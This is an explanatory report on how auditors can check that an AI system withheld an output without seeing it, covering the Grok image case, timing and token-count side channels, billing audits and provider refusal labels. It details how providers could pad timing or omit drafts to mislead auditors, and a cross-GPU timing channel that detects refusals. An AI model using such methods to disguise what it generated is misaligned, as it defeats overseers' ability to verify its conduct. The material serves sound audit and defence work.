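# Verifying that an AI system withheld an output, without inspecting what was withheld

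## What is a withheld output, and why would an auditor have to check it unseen?

A withheld output is content that an AI system could have delivered in reply to a request but did not, whether or not the system generated it. Most withheld outputs come from refusals, in which the model declines a request or a filter (a separate program or model) checks and blocks the request or a draft answer. The provider, the organisation that runs the system and controls its records, often wants credit for its refusals. Regulators, courts and people harmed by AI output often want to know whether those refusals happened. An outside auditor who investigates has to confirm that the system did not deliver the content, often without permission to see it.

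The auditor works mostly with metadata, which describes a request and its handling, such as times, sizes and status codes, but doesn't include the content. Signed logs, test requests, special hardware and mathematical proofs can provide more evidence. Few researchers have studied the problem directly. Most of the usable results come from work on billing audits, network privacy, database privacy and cryptography, and they may not apply to refusals.

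### The Grok image incident

On or around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users of the social network X could edit images they found there with Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI. According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, estimated from a sample that within eleven days Grok had generated about 3 million sexualised images on X, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to depict children. The researchers could judge age only by appearance. A smaller study by the group AI Forensics drew on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok around the turn of the year, and Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire".

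The companies responded with restrictions and assurances. They say xAI strengthened its safeguards against sexualised images of children around 4 January, including input filters that reject certain classes of request. Around 9 January, image generation became a feature for paying users. On 14 January, X announced measures to stop the Grok account from putting real people into revealing clothing. The companies' lawyers later wrote that "stringent technical safeguards" were in place worldwide by 20 January. A note by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) quotes a mid-January assurance from the company's side that Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal". It also mentions reports that on 15 January people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear.

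Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, took the matter to court. On 6 March 2026 the companies' lawyers wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok still permitted such images. On 9 March they in effect repeated the denial, complaining that they could not verify Offlimits' contrary claim without the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. That same day Offlimits uploaded a photograph of a real man, and Grok produced a video of him undressing. The judge granted the ban on 26 March, with a penalty of €100,000 a day for non-compliance. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, describes it as the first binding injunction by a European court against an AI image generator over non-consensual sexualised content.

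The companies told the Amsterdam District Court that they had rerun Offlimits' prompts and that Grok's function inside X had refused them. The court found this insufficient to dispel the doubt. The companies had also argued that a complete guarantee was technically impossible, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that Grok cannot produce the material. And they said they had never tried prompts with underage ages, because the law prohibits it. The provider was therefore asking the court to accept that Grok would not produce the most serious category of content, without having tested this itself. The ruling is interim and rests on a handful of examples. It establishes reasonable doubt about the safeguards but gives no failure rate.

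Regulators have so far reached fewer conclusions than Offlimits, despite having more power. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. In its update of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could send X legally binding requests for information, with fines for inaccurate answers. It could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that interacts with one user at a time and performs no searches. According to Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026), its researchers also studied Grok on X in February and March, using accounts that Ofcom managed. The issues that Ofcom listed in October as having been examined included how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how X moderated what they reported.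 All of these concern content that had appeared or might appear on the platform. The list does not include the requests that Grok refused. Ofcom's public page for the case, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), still showed it as open after the October update, with no finding on illegal content.

The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents and data on Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January with little to start from. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under the Act assessed Grok. The Commission's case was still pending when she wrote in December 2026.

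Researchers could sample and count the images that Grok delivered, because they were on a public platform, but refused requests left nothing for outsiders to count. The public therefore has an estimate of the failures but not of the attempts, and cannot tell whether Grok's filter stopped nine requests in ten or almost none. Outsiders could test Grok by sending their own requests, as Offlimits did. Reuters did the same and got sexualised images even after telling Grok that the people shown had not consented (Tabahriti, *L'autorité britannique de régulation des médias affirme que des inquiétudes persistent*, Reuters, October 2026). But outsiders could not confirm xAI's refusals of other people's requests. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), a draft that promotes its author's own logging standard, overstates this gap when it claims that outsiders had no mechanism at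 all to check whether refusals occurred.

### Where an answer can disappear

"Grok refused" can mean that an answer was withheld at any of several points between the user's request and the user's screen, and the traces depend on which point it was. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the home address of a named private person.

An input filter may read the request before the model does and block it. The model then never runs, so no address exists anywhere in the system. The user sees a fixed notice, an error or an empty reply. The filters xAI described to Offlimits work this way.

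If the request gets through, the model may write a refusal itself, in a sentence or two saying that it cannot help with private addresses. This takes computation, as any other answer would, because a language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The address may still never have existed as text. Some models, however, first write out hidden reasoning, and the address could appear there even though the visible reply does not include it.

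An output filter acts after the model has written a complete answer, including the address. The filter reads the draft, and the system discards it and sends a notice instead. In this case the withheld output did exist, either for a fraction of a second or for as long as the provider keeps drafts. Image generators can work the same way, with a classifier that checks the finished picture.

Many chatbots stream their answers, sending each token as the model writes it. A filter running alongside can cut the stream partway through, so the user may see the street name in an address but not the house number. The withheld output is then only the rest of the answer, which the model may or may not have written before the cut.

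AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, can also withhold output by not replying. An agent that monitors a group chat or runs on a schedule often has nothing worth sending, so its software may reserve a marker that means "no reply". When the model returns that marker, the software sends nothing. People in the chat can't tell whether the agent chose not to reply or was switched off.

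A provider may also route a sensitive request away from its strongest model to a weaker or more cautious one. The user gets an answer, perhaps a bland paragraph about public registers, and may not notice that anything is missing. The system has withheld the answer that the stronger model would have given. This form of withholding is the hardest to establish because the stronger model never generated that answer, so an auditor would have to show what would have happened if the request had not been rerouted.

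Sometimes the system fails because a server runs out of memory, a connection drops, or a time limit expires. The user gets no address, but no one decided to withhold it.

### Five things the claim can mean

A provider that reports "we withheld the output" may mean any of five things. They need separate names because evidence for one often doesn't support another.

1. Non-delivery: the content did not reach the user.
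2. Generation: the system produced the content and then held it back.
3. Decision: the cause was a decision by the model or a filter, and not a fault.
4. Rule: the system applied the rule that the provider had declared.
5. Correctness: withholding was the right decision for this request.

In the address example, when an input filter blocks the request, the claims of non-delivery, decision and rule are true, but the claim of generation is false. When an output filter blocks the address, all four claims are true. When the server crashes, only the claim of non-delivery is true, though a provider under pressure might be tempted to count the crash as a refusal. When the stream stops after the street name, even the claim of non-delivery is only partly true.

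A system can also follow its provider's declared rule and still make the wrong decision. If the rule covers all addresses, a filter that blocks the address of a public library has applied the rule faithfully but got the case wrong. A model may also rightly decline a dangerous request for an accidental reason, such as an odd word in the prompt, without the declared rule playing any part. An auditor may not be able to distinguish these cases from a log of outcomes. Kamimura accepts this limit for his own proposal, in which an entry establishes that a provider claimed a refusal and when, but not whether the refusal was correct.

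In the Dutch case, the companies reran Offlimits' prompts and Grok refused. Of the five claims, this was evidence of non-delivery, and only for those prompts, through one of Grok's several channels, on the day of the rerun. The companies used it to support the much larger claim that xAI's rules against such images worked generally. Offlimits had an easier task, because one delivered video refutes a claim of impossibility, which no number of refusals can establish. An auditor can check any kind of evidence, from a response time to a mathematical proof, by asking which of the five claims it supports and for which requests.

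### Why the auditor may not look

Some content is illegal to possess, so an auditor cannot always read what the system held back, even though doing so would settle most of this. British law prohibits possession of intimate or sexual images of anyone under 18, including, as Ofcom notes, artificial ones. An auditor who asked for a copy of a blocked image to check that the filter was right to block it could commit an offence on receiving it. A provider that generates images to test its own filter has a similar problem, as xAI's admission in Amsterdam shows. According to DIGIT, before the recent change in British law, developers could not test their models for this material because creating and possessing it was a crime, and the images could only be taken down after someone had made them.

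The British government introduced a "technology testing defence" in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025). It covers child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, told the Lords on 27 November 2025 that it would protect "authorised persons" who test and investigate technologies for such material (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026 and became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Royal Assent does not bring every provision into force, however, and whether the testing defence has taken effect remains uncertain. An auditor should check before relying on it, because the published text still marked a related provision, section 72, as not in force in August 2026. That section creates an offence of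 making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted for generating child sexual abuse images, with a defence for Ofcom's staff and for people who assist Ofcom in its online safety work.

Even a working defence would only let an authorised tester send prohibited requests and see the responses. It would offer no obvious access to what the system had already withheld from real users, and it would not help an unauthorised auditor, such as a foreign charity or a university group.

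Other content is legal to possess but unwise to share. If a model drafted a workable procedure for making a pathogen more transmissible and a filter caught it, it would be safest for no one else to read the draft. Any auditor who received a copy might misuse it or have it stolen from their computer, so circulating such drafts for an audit would undo some of the filter's benefit.

Privacy is a third reason. Requests to chatbots contain medical histories, quarrels and confessions, and a withheld answer usually repeats part of the request. The private information may be about someone other than the user. In the Offlimits case, the judge treated the video of the undressing man as unlawful processing of his personal data. Showing a withheld image of him to a panel of auditors would mean processing his data again, even if the aim was to protect him.

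Providers also have their own secrets to protect. From a set of blocked drafts, a competitor would learn a good deal about the model, and an attacker would learn the limits of what the filter allows, which is the first thing needed to write a request that stays just within them. Some of this secrecy is self-serving, but confidentiality binds regulators too. When Ofcom received a freedom of information request about X's response to its enquiries, it appears to have relied on an absolute exemption, which applies without any weighing of the public interest. Outsiders who want to know what X told Ofcom about Grok may therefore have access to neither X's own words nor the images.

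### Hash, salt, signature, commitment and bit

Several of the methods for checking content unseen rest on a few ideas from cryptography and information theory.

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data that changes if the data change. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone with the original text can recompute the fingerprint and compare, but there is no practical way to run the calculation backwards to get the text.

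One can, however, guess. If an auditor knows that a withheld answer was one of the 20,000 addresses in a certain town, a laptop can hash all 20,000 in well under a second and see which fingerprint matches. A salt prevents this. It is a random value that the provider mixes with the text before hashing, and if it is long and stays secret, the auditor would have to guess the salt along with the address, which is hopeless. (Websites also salt the passwords they store, but there the salt usually sits beside the hash and serves another purpose, to stop an attacker from testing one guess against all accounts at once.)

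A digital signature ties a statement to the holder of a private key. The provider signs "request 4711, refused, 14:03" with its private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes 14:03 to 14:05, the check fails. A valid signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true.

A commitment is a sealed value that fixes a message now without showing it. In a common construction the provider takes the message *m*, picks a long random value *r*, and publishes

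*c* = SHA-256(*r* followed by *m*).

The commitment is hiding because nobody can work out *m* from *c* while *r* stays secret. It is also binding because the provider cannot later find a different message that fits the same *c*. For example, a provider could commit on Monday to the address that its output filter blocked, then give *r* and *m* to a judge who asked for it on Friday. The judge could recompute *c* to confirm that the provider had committed to this text on Monday, but that would not show that the text had come from the model.

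Leakage is the information about the withheld content that the evidence itself reveals, and it is measured in bits. An observer who learns that an event of probability *p* occurred gains log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand. In the town with 20,000 equally likely addresses, the full address carries about 14.3 bits. If a refusal record reveals the street, and the street has 50 houses, the record reduces the number of candidates by a factor of 400 and leaks about 8.6 bits. Rare events leak more than common ones, so a label that applies to one refusal in 1,024 leaks ten bits, compared with one bit for a label that applies to half of all refusals.

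## What can timing and token counts show about a missing answer?

A user who gets no answer can still measure how long the system took to respond. Because a language model writes token by token, a long answer takes longer than a short one, even if a filter then discards it. Many providers also report how many tokens the model produced, because they charge by the token. An auditor can easily collect both kinds of evidence, which mostly help show whether the model generated an answer.

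### Where the seconds go

The response time of a chatbot is roughly a sum of five parts:

*T* = network + queue + reading + (*n* × *t*) + filters

Network time is how long the request and the reply spend travelling, and queue time is the wait for a free processor. The model then reads the whole prompt (prefill) before it writes *n* tokens at *t* seconds each. Filters add time before or after the writing. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) similarly sum the times for a prompt filter, the model, a response filter and two network delays. They note that these times add up because the steps run one after another.

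Suppose the request for a private person's address goes to a model that takes 20 milliseconds (ms) to generate each token. The network would take 100 ms in all, the queue 50 ms, reading the request 200 ms, and the input and output filters 50 ms each.

| What happened | Tokens written | Writing time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input filter blocked the request | 0 | none | 0.2 s |
| The model wrote a short refusal | 30 | 0.6 s | about 1 s |
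| The output filter discarded a full draft | 500 | 10 s | about 10.5 s |

An auditor could tell these possibilities apart by timing the response if there were no others. But a model that writes 470 tokens of hidden reasoning and then a 30-token refusal also spends ten seconds writing, and the address may appear nowhere in that reasoning. A ten-second delay is at best evidence that the model wrote about 500 tokens, whatever they contained.

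The time a model takes to read a prompt also varies. Providers keep the processed form of earlier prompts, so a model reads a prompt faster if it repeats text the system has already handled. *InputSnatch* (2024) reports 87.13% accuracy in working out from timing how much of a prompt the service had stored in this way. An auditor therefore can't subtract a fixed reading time from the total. The error would hardly matter with a short prompt and a ten-second delay, but it could matter a good deal in telling a blocked request from a very short refusal.

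### From a delay to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a measured delay should change an auditor's mind. Take a service with an output filter, no input filter and a model that never writes refusals itself, so that silence means either a discarded draft or a fault. Suppose that 95% of silences are discarded drafts and 5% are faults. The auditor then observes a delay that has probability 0.2 under a discarded draft and 0.6 under a fault. It might be a delay of thirty seconds, which few drafts need but at which the server gives up on stalled requests. The probability of a discarded draft is now

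(0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.6) = 0.19 / 0.22 ≈ 0.86

The delay is three times as likely under a fault as under a discarded draft, but a discarded draft is still much the more likely explanation because discarded drafts were so much more common to begin with. If the auditor had started from even odds, the same delay would have left the probability of a discarded draft at only 25%. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting probability, which an auditor will usually have to take from the provider's own records. That probability will be wrong if the provider has been counting crashes as refusals.

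A very short delay is more informative. At 20 ms per token, a model cannot write 500 tokens in 0.3 seconds. If a discarded draft produces a delay that short one time in a thousand, and a fault produces it half the time, the probability of a discarded draft falls from 95% to under 4%. The auditor would have to start with a probability much closer to 100% to still favor a discarded draft.

### How closely time follows length

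These probabilities are no more reliable than the link between time and token count. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, measured that link to show that it endangers users' privacy. Their attacker monitors the network traffic between a user and an AI service but can't decrypt it. The attacker knows what task the service performs, and sees the lengths of the request and reply and the time between them.

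In the first of two attacks, the service translates text and the attacker tries to identify the target language. Models need more tokens for the same sentence in some languages than in others, so the ratio of a translation's length to its token count helps identify the language. The attacker sends 1,000 requests per language to build a profile, then compares the user's traffic with it. In the second attack, the service sorts texts into two classes and explains its verdict. The attacker tries to infer the verdict from the length of the explanation, because models tend to explain one verdict at greater length than the other.

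On the researchers' own machines, time and token count had a correlation of at least 0.987 for every model. With the client in Ohio and the models on rented servers in Oregon, timing still identified the target language with an average precision of 76% to 83%, about as well as exact token counts did. But the servers handled one request at a time, while busy commercial services handle several at once.

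For GPT-4o, which the researchers could reach only through OpenAI's commercial service, the correlation between token count and response time was 0.370, so token count accounts for only about 14% of the variation in response time. Network delay varied by roughly 30%, while the time per token could more than double, so the network was not the main cause. Zhang and colleagues suspect interference from other customers' requests and speed-up techniques that disrupt the steady generation of one token at a time. To correct for this, they sent their own requests every minute and used the median of five to estimate the current speed. With the correction, they inferred GPT-4o's verdict correctly 74.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing, in a scenario where examples in the prompt exaggerated the difference in length.

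Zhang and colleagues did not test refusals. An auditor of refusals has an easier task than their attacker in one respect, because a 30-token refusal and a 500-token draft differ far more in length than two explanations do. If each token takes 20 to 40 ms, the refusal takes 0.6 to 1.2 seconds to write and the draft takes 10 to 20, so the two times remain far apart. But the auditor can't estimate length precisely, because ten seconds of writing could produce anywhere from 250 to 500 tokens. A long queue could also cause the same delay with no writing at all.

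Timing may also help detect when a provider has quietly passed a sensitive request to a weaker model, since different models produce text with different timing patterns. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports that timing alone identified the model behind encrypted traffic from cloud services with 55.40% accuracy, and that using all features of the response raised accuracy to 67.37%. These figures come from ordinary traffic, and no one has shown that they hold for rerouted requests. Even if they do, an error rate of about one in three is too high to establish that a provider rerouted a particular request.

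### Filters are mostly too fast to see

An auditor might try to confirm that a filter ran by looking for the delay it adds to the response time. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) timed ten filters, including their own. The two smallest took 4 ms per conversation turn. Granite Guardian, a filter with 8 billion parameters, took 125 ms, and Amazon's cloud filter took 235 ms. The slowest, a small general-purpose GPT model used as a filter, took 317 ms. The cloud figures include some network time.

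Khatri and colleagues cite the same work for a wider range, from 4 to 1,430 ms. The upper figure appears only in the discussion section of *DeepContext*, as the average for Granite Guardian, which the results table lists at 125 ms. The two figures may describe different runs. The discussion also quotes accuracy scores from runs in which the filter reread the entire conversation at every turn, which would slow it down. Without an explanation for the difference, 1,430 ms is a doubtful basis for any calculation.

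Both ranges overlap with ordinary noise. At 20 ms per token, a 4 ms filter takes less time than a single token, and a 317 ms filter takes about as long as 16 tokens. If the time per token doubles because the server is busy, a 30-token refusal takes 600 ms longer, which is more than the slowest filter in the table adds.

Some filters leave little to measure because they add almost no delay. *SoK* (2025), a survey of filters against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), found that most input filters add negligible delay and that a few shorten the average response time, presumably because the model doesn't have to answer blocked requests. The delay varies widely among filters that run while the model is writing. *TrajGuard* (2026) measured an average of 0.8 ms extra per request for a version that only monitors the model's internal state, and 750.2 ms for a version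 that also calls a second model every 40 tokens. Khatri and colleagues built a detector that reads the model's internal state in under 1 ms and runs while the model writes, so it adds almost nothing to the total time.

A provider could therefore run a filter on every request, or on none, and an outsider would see no difference in the response times. An auditor can learn something from timing about how much the model wrote, but very little about whether a filter withheld the answer.

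### Refusals timed from the next processor

Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) identified refusals from timing alone in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*. They put an attacker and a victim's language model on separate GPUs, the processors that run such models, in one server whose main memory both GPUs share. While the model is writing, the attacker's memory reads slow down by a few nanoseconds. The attacker records how long the slowdown lasts, and classes a short slowdown as a refusal and a long one as an answer. The attacker sends the model no requests and sees neither the prompt nor the reply.

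The results varied widely between models. On a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the method reached a balanced accuracy of 0.955 over 44 prompts. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on refusals and on answers, so guessing gives 0.5.) On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, it worked in two of three runs, with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.82. On Llama-3.1-8B it was unreliable, although answers took 90 to 120 seconds longer than refusals. In two of the three runs the detector misjudged where one reply ended and the next began, and in the third it did no better than chance. Mistral-7B refused only 2 of 22 forbidden prompts and answered the rest at full length, so there were almost no refusals to detect.

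The method also works only if the model sends data to main memory steadily while it writes and requests arrive a couple of seconds apart. Song and colleagues found no signal when they tried to detect activity in the kind of serving software that companies use in production, which moves data in bursts.

An auditor would rarely be able to rent the neighbouring GPU in a provider's server. A more basic limit, which would also apply to an auditor with a stopwatch, is that the experiment only detects short replies. Its rule would class a correct one-word answer as a refusal. It would also class a full draft as an answer even if an output filter later discarded it, since the model spent just as long writing it. The attack works only on refusals that the model writes itself, and only if they are reliably shorter than its answers.

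*MasterKey* (2023) treated a chatbot's response time, which outsiders can measure, as a possible sign of when its safeguards stopped an answer. No published study appears to report how often an ordinary user or an auditor could correctly identify refusals from response time alone.

### Counting tokens that no outsider can read

The closest tested case of checking unseen text comes from billing disputes. Providers of reasoning models charge for both the hidden reasoning and the visible answer, and the hidden part is usually much longer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, found that OpenAI's o1 model wrote about 39 hidden tokens for every visible one, and o3 about 25. The customer sees only the total on the bill. A dishonest provider could report a higher number, or could pad the reasoning with filler that takes little compute to generate, so that the count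 is accurate but includes useless text. An auditor has to confirm that the hidden text exists and how long it is without reading it, as would an auditor of discarded drafts.

In *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method by members of the same group, the provider commits to the hidden text. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and runs it through an embedding model, a program chosen by the auditor that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Each token gets a fingerprint that joins its own embedding to the embedding of its block. The provider hashes every fingerprint, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. This structure is called a hash tree. The provider gives the auditor the final hash, called the root, which is a commitment to all the fingerprints at once.

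If a customer doubts the bill, they pick some blocks, and some tokens within them, at random. The provider hands over those tokens' fingerprints and the neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root. For 512 tokens, each path has nine of these hashes. The auditor recomputes the root, and a mismatch shows that a fingerprint was not in the original tree. A provider that has claimed 512 tokens but written only 300 must therefore invent the other 212 before it sends the root.

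A relevance check is meant to catch forged tokens. Two small neural networks score whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the final answer. The audit starts with 30% of the blocks, checks more if the scores are poor, and flags the provider if it has checked every block without a pass. CoIn detected 94.7% of inflated counts in the best case, but only 40.1% when the provider had forged just 10% of the tokens.

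The trusted auditor in this scheme sees the prompt, the final answer, the reported counts and the embeddings of the sampled text. Anyone who has the embedding model can run the whole vocabulary through it and find which token matches each sampled embedding. Sun and colleagues therefore count the sampled tokens as visible, and put them at less than 4% of the hidden text. In a discarded draft of 500 tokens, that is fewer than 20 tokens, which could easily include the name of a street. The block embeddings also reveal something about the subject of the rest.

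CoIn's relevance check would also not work for refusals. The check compares hidden text with the final answer, which in a refusal is a sentence such as "I can't help with that". A real draft of a private address has little in common with that sentence, so an honest provider might fail the audit. An auditor could compare the draft with the prompt instead, but CoIn's networks are not trained for that comparison, and a provider could pass it by having a cheap model write something on the prompt's subject.

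In *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that cryptographic checks give little assurance when the provider runs the whole system and can choose what to expose. Their alternative, PALACE, predicts how long the reasoning should have been and flags the bill if the reported token count is too far from the prediction. It requires no evidence about the hidden text in a particular case.

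The provider first releases a sample of prompts, complete reasoning and answers. The auditor trains a small language model on general questions to estimate the length of the reasoning from the prompt and the answer, then refines it separately for fields such as mathematics, programming and medicine. In this second stage, a prediction *ŷ* of a true length *y* earns the reward

max(0, 1 − |*ŷ* − *y*| / *y*)

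so an exact prediction earns 1, one that is off by a quarter earns 0.75, and one that is off by 100% or more earns nothing. When a customer submits a bill, a separate program sorts the prompt by field and selects the matching version of the model.

Wang and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it falls within 33% of the true length. In the result they highlight, PALACE managed this 63.81% of the time, while the simpler methods stayed below 50%. The tolerance is generous. One bill they reproduce lists 2,624 hidden tokens for OpenAI's o4-mini on a word problem, so any prediction between about 1,760 and 3,490 would have counted as correct. Errors of this size may partly cancel out over thousands of bills, so PALACE is better suited to judging a provider's billing habits than to settling a dispute over one request.

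The method has a worse problem with refusals, because it needs the final answer. The answer to a mathematical question contains a good deal of information about how hard the question was, but a refusal replaces it with a sentence that is much the same for every request. The auditor would have to predict the length of the missing text from the prompt alone, and nobody has reported how well that works. Results from methods that use little information are discouraging. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, simple networks that predicted the length of hidden reasoning were right in between 20% and 44% of cases, depending on the subject and the scoring method.

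### Who can falsify the numbers

A customer can recount the visible tokens but must rely on the provider's count of the hidden ones, which the provider can easily falsify. CoIn limits this by fixing the fingerprints early, but the provider still chooses what text to fingerprint. PALACE also depends on the provider for honest training data.

Another limitation of billing audits such as CoIn and PALACE is that they are built to catch providers that report too many tokens in order to charge more. A provider accused of generating illegal content may instead gain from reporting too few, because it would much rather say that an input filter stopped the request than admit that its model produced the content and a later check caught it. CoIn would not catch this, because the provider can leave the whole draft out of the hash tree it commits to, and every token sampled from the smaller tree will still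 be genuine.

Response time is harder to falsify, but only in one direction, because a provider can slow any reply by holding it back. *Mirage* (2026) pads response times to stop attackers from using them to discover what is in a service's store of processed prompts, and describes the overhead as small and predictable. The overhead is larger when the padding has to hide the length of the output. Zhang and colleagues estimate that delaying every translation to match the slowest language would add about 13% to the response time for two of their models and 93% for the third. A provider would have to delay every 30-token refusal by an extra 9.4 seconds to make it look like a discarded 500-token draft. Delaying only the handful of requests that an auditor is likely to examine would add almost no overhead to the service as a whole.

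Honest providers also distort the timing. *Whisper Leak* (2025) showed that network eavesdroppers can infer the topic of a user's prompt from the timing and size of encrypted messages. According to *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), major providers already send tokens in batches and pad their messages to hinder such attacks. These defenses also deprive an auditor of the timing and size signals, so the auditor can't treat their loss as a sign of bad faith.

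A provider can't make its model write faster than the hardware allows. If it claims to have discarded a 500-token draft and the reply came back in 0.3 seconds, the model would have had to write more than 1,600 tokens a second. The auditor can test whether the model comes anywhere near that speed by sending it ordinary requests at the same time, as Zhang and colleagues did. The check is much weaker against a provider that denies its model wrote anything. If a request that the input filter supposedly blocked took ten seconds, the provider can blame the queue, and only a status code or some other record of the fault might contradict it. But that explanation would stop being believable if supposedly blocked requests repeatedly took ten seconds while ordinary ones passed through without delay.

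## Do status codes and trigger records show that the system chose not to answer?

An auditor who doubts a provider's explanation for a delay can check it against the labels returned with the reply. Companies that sell access to their models through an API (an interface for sending requests from one program to another) attach machine-readable labels to almost every response. The labels give the reason the response ended, and some include a trigger record, which names the policy area or filter behind a block. The auditor can collect the labels without reading any content, but the provider writes them, and one label often covers several causes.

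### What four providers return

Every HTTP response carries a status code. Codes in the 200s mean success, those in the 400s mean a problem with the request, and those in the 500s mean a server failure. Providers report refusals differently. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a block by one of the company's filters returns code 200, and a separate field gives the reason. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* lists an error for a blocked prompt but a success for a blocked answer. Google's *Safety settings* treats both as errors. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers the company's cloud platform, has one field for blocked prompts and another for blocked answers. OpenAI's *Response object* has a label for responses that a content filter left incomplete and a separate content type for refusals that the model writes.

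| Service | Field and values after a block | Model or filter? | Partial text | Billing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "stop_reason" is "refusal"; the category is "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm", "reasoning_extraction", "general_harms" or null | Filter | The customer keeps what has already streamed but should discard it | Anthropic charges for streamed output; it charges for blocks before any output in three categories |
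| OpenAI | "incomplete_details.reason" is "content_filter", or an error such as "cyber_policy" | Filter; the model's own refusals have the type "refusal" | None if a check fails before streaming starts; an error can also interrupt a stream | OpenAI's pages on safety checks give no rule |
| Google, Gemini API | Error 400 with "safety", "jailbreak", "prohibited_content" or "blocklist", among others | Filter, but "safety" covers both prompts and answers | Google does not return blocked content | *Safety settings* gives no rule |
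| Google, cloud platform | "blockReason" for prompts; "finishReason" for answers, such as "SAFETY", "SPII" or "OTHER" | Filter, except for "OTHER" and unspecified reasons | The filter clears the answer | The example of a blocked answer counts only prompt tokens |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | Error 400 with "content_filter" for prompts; "finish_reason" is "content_filter" for answers | Filter | The customer keeps streamed segments; other calls rarely return any | Microsoft charges for the prompt and for tokens written before the block |

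These records differ most in what they show about generation. Anthropic customers can have a blocked request retried automatically on another model. If a filter stops the first model partway through a non-streaming answer, the customer never sees the draft, but Anthropic's record of each attempt still includes the draft's output token count. That is direct, if unverified, evidence that the model wrote something and the system held it back. In an example of a blocked answer in Google's documentation, the filter rated the content as dangerous with a probability score of 0.95. Yet the usage record gives 38 prompt tokens and a total of 38, as if the model had written nothing. An auditor who relied on the count would wrongly conclude that an input filter had stopped the request. Live responses may differ from this illustration.

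A charge is also poor evidence that the model generated anything. Anthropic bills customers for some refusals that arrive before any output. It does this in the three categories where it measures few false positives, to discourage people from probing its safeguards at scale.

### One label, several causes

OpenAI's "cyber_policy" error can mean that a filter flagged a request as suspicious. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the same code also applies when OpenAI has temporarily revoked a customer's access to a model because of earlier traffic. A harmless request would then get the same error as a request for malware. The auditor could conclude that OpenAI had withheld an answer, but not that it did so because of what this request contained.

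Google's labels group policy blocks with requests the system can't handle. The cloud platform's "OTHER" covers every reason that lacks its own code, and Google notes beside it that the system does not support all languages. The error list for Google's newer interface puts "language", for requests in an unsupported language, under the same heading as "safety" and "prohibited_content". A count of everything under that heading would include requests the system could not have answered anyway. The list keeps server failures and timeouts separate, which helps an auditor exclude crashes.

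Server load can also affect the number of refusals. When a filter blocks a request and the second model is too busy to take it, Anthropic returns the original refusal, and warns that fallbacks "degrade to refusals under load". The label is accurate because a filter did block the request, but the customer would have received an answer if traffic had been lighter. A rise in refusals might therefore reflect heavier traffic with no change in the rules. A field that recommends another model to try helps identify these cases.

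The fallback record also makes rerouting much easier to see, because the response identifies the model that answered and marks where one model took over from another. For about an hour after a handoff, though, the system may send turns straight to the second model. Those turns have no handoff mark because no model declined them, so the auditor has to check the list of attempts.

Some refusals have no refusal label. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists refusals that the model writes itself as ordinary text responses, so they look the same as answers to an auditor who reads only the labels. Anthropic's billing guide for its Claude Fable 5 model contradicts this and gives them the "refusal" label too. An auditor would have to test the model to find out which is right. In Anthropic's service for running agents, a refused turn can carry the label for a normal finish, so the auditor has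 to check a second field. An error log would miss refusals by Anthropic's filters, because they count as successes.

An empty reply may not be a refusal. Claude sometimes treats its turn as complete and returns two or three tokens with no content. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists these replies under the normal label "end_turn". In *Responses API* (2026), a developer reported that some OpenAI models used up their token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no message. The customer saw a blank answer and a nonzero token count, as they might if a filter had discarded a draft. Only the reason field, "max_output_tokens", showed that the model had reached its token limit.

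According to Microsoft's documentation, if the filter is down or too slow, Microsoft sends the answer unfiltered with code 200 and adds an error message to the filter results. An auditor who wants to know whether a filter ran on every request should search the delivered answers for this error message, because it won't appear among the refusals.

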